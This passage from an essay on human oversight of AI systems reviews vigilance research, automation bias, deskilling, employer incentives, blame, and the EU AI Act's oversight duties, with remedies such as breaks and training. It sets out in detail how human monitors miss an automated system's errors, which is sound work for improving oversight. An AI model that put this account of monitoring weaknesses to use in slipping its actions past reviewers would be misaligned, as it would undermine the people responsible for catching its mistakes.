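All but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. But the work was still repetitive, and they still couldn't tell whether most of their feedback made a difference. They also lacked a shared standard. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same kind of behaviour to be a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. A screen can show tutors where they disagree, but somebody with authority over the course has to decide how the assistant should behave.

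Even the popular changes had uneven effects. Tutors praised the contact with their peers, but all but one rated the work as sociable as before or less so. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of a busy term, and there was no comparison group. The study gives some evidence about what makes oversight feel worth doing, but it doesn't show that the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

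### Would better tools be enough?

Someone who builds these tools could reply that most of the failures so far come from how the tools present information. The programmer approved a line of code because the prompt didn't show what the line would do. If it had read "This will delete your entire home directory, including your photographs", almost anyone would have refused. On this view, clearer explanations, fuller logs and previews of an action's effects will solve the problem without redesigning jobs or organisations.

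Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but don't think they are enough. They add that people rarely study every detail, and that explanations can be wrong or anchor people's judgment. Tools help people who have the time, skill and motive to use them, but can't give people any of these.

The objection is largely right for a single decision with a visible consequence. The experiments on displays found real gains, and a preview of the files to be deleted takes very little effort to read. The objection is weaker where no single action shows the harm, as with a biased hiring score, or where more information gives the overseer more than anyone can read.

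The evidence is stronger for some parts of the reply than for others. Reviewers clearly need time, but Shi and colleagues found that spending much longer on an item didn't consistently make people more accurate. An extra minute may do little for a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. The evidence for skill is better. DeepMind's raters gained more than seven points between rounds without any assistance, while the best display had added four on the harder sentences. This shows that skill is worth improving as well as the display, but not that practice helps more than design, because the two figures come from different sets of sentences.

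The argument that motive matters rests mainly on what overseers say. After three months and six changes, one tutor still asked whether anyone would value the reviews and use them to improve the assistant. A better screen could have shown the tutor how the reviews were being used, but only if someone had been acting on them.

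## Keeping overseers alert and skilled

Even with a good display, an overseer may miss an error because their attention has drifted over the past hour, or because months of letting the system do the work have left them unable to recognise it. Rest can restore attention, but not a lost skill such as reading a build script. People who claim that AI wears down its overseers often treat these two losses as one, although the evidence on attention is much older and stronger than the evidence on skill.

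### Attention on a long watch

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were trained and clearly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a test Mackworth devised. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face one step a second and reported when it skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes, or about 1% of the time. Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of the two-hour session. Shalev calls the fall drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press review written with tank crews in mind, puts it at about 10% in the first 30 minutes,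 with a slower decline afterwards.

People who rested for 30 minutes after the first half hour recovered fully. A telephone message urging people to try harder also sharply improved performance, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Giving another group a second display and telling them to expect more signals when an aircraft entered a danger zone made no difference. According to Noyes, who wrote a short history of this research, Mackworth also found that shorter working periods and feedback helped.

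Later experiments found that at least half of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes. But in several experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. In another, with three displays, performance fell from the first signal. Training may explain some of the difference, because people who had practised a task over hundreds of trials, until it became automatic, performed it steadily. Reading an unfamiliar command is unlikely to become automatic in that way.

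A falling catch rate can mean that a person has become worse at telling signals from background, or just more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with a measure of sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a reviewer begins the morning by stopping 80% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and an hour later stops 60% and 3%. Sensitivity is about 2.1 both times. The reviewer can still tell the two kinds of action apart as well as before, but now wants stronger evidence before refusing.

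The National Academies review concludes that the vigilance decrement often reflects this kind of shift, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity tends to fall only in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to make out, events come fast or the person has to hold a lot in memory. Reviewing an agent's long plan is more like those tasks than watching a clock face is. In Anthropic's test, people may have blocked less after 50 prompts because they had lost sensitivity, become more reluctant to block, or both.

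People also detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of all events. Giving an overseer fewer requests an hour might therefore help even if the share of dangerous requests were no higher. But these experiments mostly used flashes, tones and pointers, so how much, if at all, this would help with approval prompts is unknown.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

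Mackworth's participants had no machine to help them, but overseers watch a system that does most of the job correctly, which gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched the gauges for faults. For some, the software caught a constant share of the faults, and for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing the faults it missed.

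Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give fuller details of an experiment with this design and 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The constant system caught either 14 in every block or 9 in every block, and the varying one alternated between those two levels. After 40 minutes, people with the varying system were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those with the constant system remained low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the varying group.

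People whose system missed 7 of every 16 faults were no more watchful than people whose system missed 2. The groups were small, so a modest difference might not have shown up. But the system's consistency seems to have made people less watchful than its quality did. This is a problem for developers, who normally want an agent to behave consistently.

People in the 1993 study detected faults very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whatever the automation did. This suggests that a programmer who inspects an agent while trying to finish a project is more likely to miss faults than someone who only inspects. Dedicated inspectors may still be at risk, though. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as looking for cancer on scans.

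Professional pilots make these errors too. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and others in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Later, in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated routes on which they could make two kinds of error. An omission error means failing to act because the automation gave no alert. A commission error means following a wrong automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, the classic simulator studies recorded error rates of around 55% in cases where pilots could have checked. Omission errors were more common among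 the experienced pilots.

Researchers can blame the automation for such errors only if they know how people do on the same events without it. Skitka made that comparison in *Automation*, a report to NASA, with 80 students who tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (The report's discussion gives the aided students 65% accuracy on these events, but the average implies 59%.) On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate.

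The aid still raised the total score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, but that gain would matter little if the six unannounced events were emergencies such as engine fires.

The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events on average, when it actually announced 94%. They already knew it was imperfect, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice that the system can make mistakes. They relied on it anyway, perhaps because checking everything is tiring. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Students in a laboratory had little at stake, but the pilots' results suggest that professional pride doesn't remove the problem.

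### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why attention and skill tend to fail together. Her argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which are mostly the routine ones. The operator is left to watch the machine and to take over when it can't cope.
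2. Without routine work, the operator gets out of practice. Both physical skill and the ability to recall the right procedure fade with disuse.
3. The operator also loses situation awareness. Someone who runs a plant by hand carries a picture of its current state, whereas someone who has been watching a quiet panel has to build that picture while the fault develops.
4. The machine hands over control when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than the routine work required.

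Better automation therefore makes the problem worse, because the operator practises less and the remaining failures are stranger. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which their successors won't have. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about people who learn a task with an AI agent from the start. It applies equally to the next generation of child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County.

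The argument applies to some overseers more than others. Lost situation awareness is most dangerous when the process doesn't pause. Reactions in a chemical plant continue while the operator thinks, but an agent stopped at an approval prompt does nothing, so the programmer can spend 20 minutes working out which folder it is in. That extra time won't help a programmer who can no longer read the command for lack of practice.

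Reviewing is also a form of practice. A programmer who reads an agent's code every day may get worse at writing code but stay as good at reading it, or even get better. So the claim that oversight makes people worse overseers needs evidence that they lose the skills that review depends on.

### Has anyone measured a loss of skill?

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors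 were now missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would once have found them.

But the study is observational. The researchers didn't assign some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it over the same months, so some other change may explain the result. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for a specialist to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have just become used to a machine showing them where to look, a habit they might lose within days.

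*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work about 936 examples of how they had used it. Greater confidence in the AI went with less critical thinking, and greater confidence in one's own ability went with more. The survey relied on people's own reports of how much they thought and didn't test how well they could think. It also can't show a decline, because it was taken at only one time. Thinking less may be reasonable when someone trusts the AI with a simple task, such as tidying up a routine memo.

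Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group. Mitchell and colleagues cite this as initial evidence that the cognitive loss "may be measurable". The weaker connectivity could equally reflect lower effort, since people presumably do less mental work when a machine writes the sentences. To show a lasting loss, researchers have to take the tool away and test people again. A fourth session did this, but only 18 people took part, and some of them switched the other way, from no tool to ChatGPT.

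Pilots have a longer history of overseeing automation. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported on a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need when something unexpected happens.

The finding closest to oversight comes from *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), which reports that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors, as the design view predicts. However, the paper is an opinion article that describes the research without giving sample sizes or the size of the effect. People who overlook an obvious error may also have stopped checking rather than forgotten how, and getting people to check again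 might not restore a lost skill.

These results justify concern about people who use AI for work they must also be able to judge. But the results are too weak for an organisation to estimate how quickly its overseers will lose their skill, and none of the studies followed people for months in a job whose main purpose was to catch a system's mistakes.

### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are real but modest, and will shrink as people get used to agents and learn how far to trust them, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. If so, organisations could spend heavily on a problem that would soon go away on its own.

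There is some evidence for this. DeepMind's fact-checkers improved by more than seven points between rounds with no new help. People's tendency to defer to a machine also isn't fixed, because they trust it less after seeing it fail, sometimes too much less. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes reject its advice even when it is clearly better than their own judgement.

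Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents differ in kind from search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge. An agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan, so the user has to keep track of what has happened, what the agent is trying to do and what the action will lead to. They add that more and more people report losing focus, and that new capabilities arrive faster than anyone can adapt.

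The difference between a page and a plan is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but feedback may matter even more. Someone who opens a useless search result finds out within seconds and can learn from it. A programmer who approves a command that quietly weakens a server's security may hear about it a year later, or never. Every such approval looks like a success, so the programmer learns to trust the agent more than it deserves. This would also explain how experienced pilots could make more omission errors than inexperienced ones, because pilots who have used reliable equipment for years have rarely seen it miss something.

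The other parts of the reply are weaker. Reports of lost focus show that some people are struggling now, which people who raise the objection already accept. Rapid progress could support either side, since a new model may fail in ways its overseers haven't learned to expect but may also fail less often.

A long experiment could show whether overseers adapt to the work or are worn down by it. Researchers would randomly assign overseers either to work with an agent all the time or to spend part of each week doing the same work unaided. Every few months, they would measure each group's catch rate on errors of equal difficulty, its false alarm rate, and how well its members do the job alone. If people adapt, catch rates should dip at first and then recover without help from the employer. If oversight wears them down, catch rates should keep falling, and fall further in the group that never works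 unaided.

Comparing results by time of day would help to separate attention from skill. People who do well at nine in the morning but badly at noon need rest, while those whose nine o'clock results have worsened over a year have lost skill that rest won't restore. The researchers would also have to keep testing people on the same version of the agent, or at least on the same kind of errors, because otherwise an improvement in the agent could look like a decline in the people.

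### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers take a range of measures to protect overseers. Older experiments support several of these measures, though most of those experiments used tasks much simpler than supervising an agent.

| Measure | Test subjects | Result | Place in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Mackworth's clock watchers | Full recovery after 30 minutes' rest | Proposed |
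| Shorter shifts | Mackworth's clock watchers | Better detection | Proposed |
| Switching between automated and manual work | 24 young adults in a flight simulation | Some benefit, and no lasting cost on return to manual work | Proposed |
| Regular work without the system | Established practice for pilots | Effect on catching a system's errors unknown | Proposed |
| Training in likely errors | 144 students in a flight simulation | Fewer commission errors, no fewer omission errors | Proposed |
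| A second person | The same students | No fewer errors of either kind | Proposed for consequential actions |

**Breaks and shifts** suit people who watch continuously. Covering one screen day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time staff. If each person alternates 30 minutes of watching with 30 minutes of other useful work, the rota needs more than eight people. Breaks would do little for the invented company, because its shortlist of 1,000 requests a year comes to about four per working day across all its programmers, too few to tire anyone. Its problem is that each request interrupts someone who is thinking about something else.

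**Rotation** can mean moving to a different task, or doing the same task with and without AI. Parasuraman and colleagues tried a very fast version in a separate experiment in the 1992 report. Participants did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then software took over one of them for ten minutes before they took it back. While the software ran that task, people generally did better at the other two, though the benefit faded with practice. They did no worse when they took the task back. But the experiment didn't test whether switching made people better at catching the software's failures, and we can infer little from it about the effects of spending ten weeks away from a task.

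**Regular unaided work** is the obvious way to make up for lost practice. The World Economic Forum article compares it with the rule that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and argues that employers should require it instead of relying on good intentions. Half a day every two weeks would take 5% of a programmer's time. The Polish study gives a reason to check whether such practice works. In the three months after the tool arrived, the doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than any employer is likely to schedule. If the tool caused the fall in detection, that practice didn't prevent it.

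Practice also can't raise a person's skill above the level they started with. According to the same article, experts with doctorates answer about 65% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of advanced science, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. A chemist who works unaided every Friday will still be a poor judge of the model's answers to such questions. The case for practice is stronger where the overseer has information that the system lacks, like the programmer who knows which folders matter.

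**Training people about likely errors** has the best experimental support of the measures aimed at automation bias, but its effect was limited. Skitka's second experiment put 144 students in one- or two-person crews and gave them one of three kinds of instruction. Some were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others were told they must. The rest also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. That explanation cut the average number of commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Being told to check had no measurable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. None of the instructions reduced omission errors.

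The difference makes sense because a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where a trained person can recognize when to be suspicious. But when the aid misses an event, the person gets no cue and has to keep scanning the gauges to catch it. If the same holds for agents, training should help people who respond to approval prompts more than people who let the agent run and step in when they notice something wrong, as many experienced Claude Code users seem to do.

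Training can also change what people expect to find. In vigilance experiments, people who practised with frequent signals later did better than people who had practised with rare ones, even when signals were rare for both groups. Before giving reviewers real commands, an organisation could train them on sets in which a third of the commands are dangerous. It should also record their false alarms, because a reviewer who has just seen dozens of dangerous commands may refuse more commands of all kinds, including safe ones.

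**A second reviewer** may not reduce errors. In Skitka's experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as students working alone. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so neither student was free to watch full time. People may also try less hard when they share a job. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as people working alone. Two reviewers might avoid this if each decided separately, without knowing whether the other had looked, but Skitka's crews worked side by side, so the experiment didn't test that.

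## Authority, incentives and the law

An alert and skilled overseer may still approve a harmful decision if refusing it would cause trouble at work. The employer therefore has to give overseers the power to stop the system and enough time to review its decisions, and must not punish them for refusing or reward them for approving.

### What the employer has to provide

People who have the authority to override an algorithm may not be free to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An employer that wants to know whether its overseers have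 real power should find out what happened to the last few people who overrode the system.

It is easier to check whether overseers have enough time. A hiring manager with one eight-hour day for 600 applicants has 48 seconds for each. The manager may be allowed to watch any of the 15-minute interviews, but has time for at most 32.

Rejecting a system's score can feel risky even when no manager forbids it. The EDPS notes that overseers may hold back because the system could later turn out to have been right. Wrongly rejecting a score is the overseer's mistake alone, whereas accepting a wrong score repeats an error the system has already made.

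In the invented company, 1 in 500 requests is dangerous. Suppose a programmer can't tell which ones, and refusing a harmless request annoys a colleague. The programmer is then better off approving requests unless the penalty for letting a dangerous one through is about 500 times as bad as the annoyance. The company could threaten a penalty that large, but that would only make programmers refuse more requests of every kind. The company would do better to make justified refusals painless and help programmers recognise the dangerous requests.

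Oversight can fail even when people have the knowledge and power to intervene, if they are rewarded for approving. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

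Employees may also put the organisation's interests first when they have no target to meet. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. An employer that wants its overseers to correct unfair decisions has to tell them that fairness matters more than filling the post quickly, and judge their work accordingly.

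A sensible employer would make overriding an AI's recommendation take no more effort than accepting it. If only overrides need a written reason, a busy reviewer will more often accept a doubtful recommendation. The employer could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of both overrides and acceptances.

### When the overseer takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how overseers can be blamed for accidents involving technology they had only limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

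One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

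Less than two weeks later, in a front-page headline, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission recommended better design of the controls, but also said that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Workers had set off the accident while trying to clear a recurring blockage. Managers had known about the blockage for weeks, yet kept the reactor running.

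Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error, not the errors of the people who designed the control room or decided to postpone repairs.

She also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were off while the software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

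The driver was partly to blame. According to the EDPS, investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone. But they also found that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure its safety drivers were watching the road. An overseer who is partly at fault can still be given too much of the blame.

Elish studied a few famous accidents and how the American press reported them, so her work doesn't show how often operators take undue blame or how courts treat them. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the causes and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are most exposed to blame just after a sudden, highly publicised accident, when nobody yet knows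 the cause.

Rules can also push blame towards the operator. Under American certification standards, Elish explains, an aircraft's autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If confusion between the pilot and the automation then causes a crash, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. A law on AI oversight could have the same effect if it required only that the developer supply a stop button.

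### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act goes further, at least in its opening requirement. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems with suitable interfaces and in such a way that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The system that scores job interviews would normally be covered, but a coding agent that tidies a programmer's files would not.

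This is close to the design view. Article 14 also names automation bias, so its drafters can't have assumed that a person's presence is enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says the Act appears to be the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation is important because a second person helped Skitka's crews so little, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer. The EDPS points out that this knowledge can bias the second judgement. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where mistaken identity can be especially harmful.

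Other parts of Article 14 would allow something much closer to an add-on. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. So the provider could design very little and give the deployer a list of measures. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum catch rate, specify how long a review should take, or require a trial with real overseers. Its five requirements for what overseers must be able to do can be met in very different ways, as the hiring system shows.

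| What the overseer must be able to do | A minimal version | A version built around the hiring manager |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it goes wrong | Accuracy figures in the manual | A warning beside any score based on a poor transcript |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A notice at login | A sample of interviews to rate before seeing the scores |
| Interpret the output correctly | A page explaining the scale | The relevant parts of the recording beside the score |
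| Disregard or reverse the output | An override button | An override as quick to use as an acceptance |
| Intervene or stop the system | A stop button | A stop button and a way to carry on hiring without the system |

It is uncertain whether the minimal version would be legal. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty on automation bias as only a duty to notify. They argue that this would be wrong because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that requirement is meaningless if a provider never checks whether its notice works. Theirs is the better reading of the article as a whole. But the wording on automation bias requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it, and measures should be "appropriate and proportionate". A provider's lawyers could use this wording to argue that a notice is enough.

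The deployer's main duty on oversight, in Article 26, is to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The authority requirement would rule out the Polish managers' ban on overrides, and "support" could include enough time. Neither Article 14 nor this duty mentions performance targets or protects a reviewer from punishment for refusing. A deployer could therefore appoint a trained manager with full authority and still pay them by the number of posts they fill.

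Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this division of duties. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, tiredness and the working environment. They think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving deployers a similar duty for those causes.

The Act also leaves a gap for some systems where automation bias matters, because a provider can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. A provider can therefore cite human review as a reason to avoid the rules that would have protected the quality of that review. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that providers should first have to check their safeguards against automation bias.

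### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet, because the AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

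Companies therefore have time to test their oversight before it becomes compulsory, and courts haven't yet had to decide what "effectively" means. Much will depend on harmonised standards, the technical documents that explain how to comply, which were still being prepared when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guide to Article 14, the *Human Oversight Guideline*, but a national guide can't settle the article's meaning for the whole EU.

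Data protection law already sets a different test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how lenders actually decided. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a decision counts as automated if it rests decisively on an automated result, even when a person could have decided otherwise. A company could therefore meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make decisions that the GDPR treats as automated.

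### Meaningful or effective?

Rules and guidance on oversight often use "meaningful" and "effective" interchangeably, but the EDPS separates them. Oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved, has the power and position to monitor the system properly, and improves its decisions instead of going through a formality. It is effective when this involvement has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

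The definitions overlap, since both mention better decisions. The distinction is most useful if "meaningful" describes the overseer's position and "effective" describes the result. An inspector could then use job descriptions, workloads and records of overrides to judge whether oversight is meaningful. Judging whether it is effective requires counting the errors the overseers corrected and those they introduced. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiments were free to choose whether to follow a recommendation, but that freedom didn't lead them to prefer the fair recommendations.

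### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

Suppose a rejected applicant claims that the hiring manager accepted a score of 54% because of automation bias. The manager may have been biased, may have watched the interview and agreed with the score, or may have had no time to watch it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it is rarely possible to tell which from a single decision. Psychologists usually establish a bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and recreating a company's review process as an experiment would probably cost too much for a lawsuit.

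Courts could infer that an overseer was aware of automation bias, as they infer intent in criminal law, but an overseer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. After Skitka's students had the bias explained to them, they made fewer errors of one kind but not of the other. A provider could therefore show that every overseer had passed a quiz on automation bias without showing that any of them reviewed better.

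Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the most practical evidence. An expert could examine what the provider told overseers about the bias, or check how quickly they made their decisions. If a manager confirmed 600 scores in 50 minutes, or five seconds each, the manager clearly didn't review the interviews. But this wouldn't prove that a careful review would have changed the applicant's result.

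That proof requires knowing what the right result was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the company invites four of the men and three of the women. The provider's fairness test requires each group's invitation rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the process fails, though inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A manager might still judge the process fair, and European discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. If the provider, the manager and a court can disagree about whether the result was unfair, it is hard to show that automation bias caused the manager to miss the unfairness.

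The duty could also lead a provider that fears a fine for automation bias to encourage overseers to doubt the system, for example by attaching warnings to sound results. The deployer and the applicants would then be harmed when overseers overruled sound scores. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may allow this harm because it treats people's own mistakes as preferable to mistakes they copy from a machine.

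They recommend that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering automation bias and other biases. The most demanding version would require testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little willingness to pay for this. A cheaper version would be a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. It would be easier to enforce but would bring back the risk of compliance only on paper.

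### Green's case against relying on oversight

Laux and Ruschemeier want to make the oversight duty work better. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments shouldn't rely on such duties at all. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and found three approaches:

- 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means
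- 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion
- 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

An agency can avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The other two approaches require more of people, but Green argues that the evidence is against these approaches too. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from the recommendations of tools that predict a defendant's risk, but mostly to detain people the tools recommended releasing. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

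This evidence shows that people often fail at oversight, both by accepting bad recommendations and by overriding good ones, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's errors, as Green acknowledges, and they had information that the tool lacked. A judge who overrides a recommendation isn't necessarily wrong, because the tools leave out things that judges have to consider. Treating people with the same score differently by race is much harder to defend.

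Green's second criticism is that an oversight rule can make a bad system acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this contradictory because if the scores can't change sentences, there is no reason to use them, and if they can, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

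A score can arguably influence a decision without settling it, as a character reference does, but the safeguard then depends on judges knowing how much the score influenced them. Green cites experiments in which people unknowingly gave more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasised.

The rule can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the technology blamed the police who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, which means investigators would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more responsibility than the detectives because they had put such a system into use.

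These cases show that officials use human oversight to defend doubtful systems. They don't show how many of those systems governments would have rejected without that defence. Some agencies might have adopted them anyway, with no reviewer.

### Evidence first, then a public decision

Green wants an institution to justify the whole arrangement of algorithm and human overseers, in two stages, before it uses the algorithm for a high-stakes decision. He doesn't propose to remove the overseers.

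In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses, which for Green include police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the system was. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of judgement. A trustworthy one can have the main role in a decision that needs little. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

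The agency must also show that people and the algorithm can work together. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would do the job. The agency would keep monitoring how people use the algorithm after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. It should assume that the proposed oversight won't work until there is evidence that it does.

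In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council discusses the department's report at an open meeting before deciding. For state and federal agencies, he proposes adapting the process in which American agencies publish draft rules and respond to public comments.

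The first stage addresses the main weakness of Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate this with real overseers. The experiments would have to be realistic, though, with errors as rare as they are on the job.

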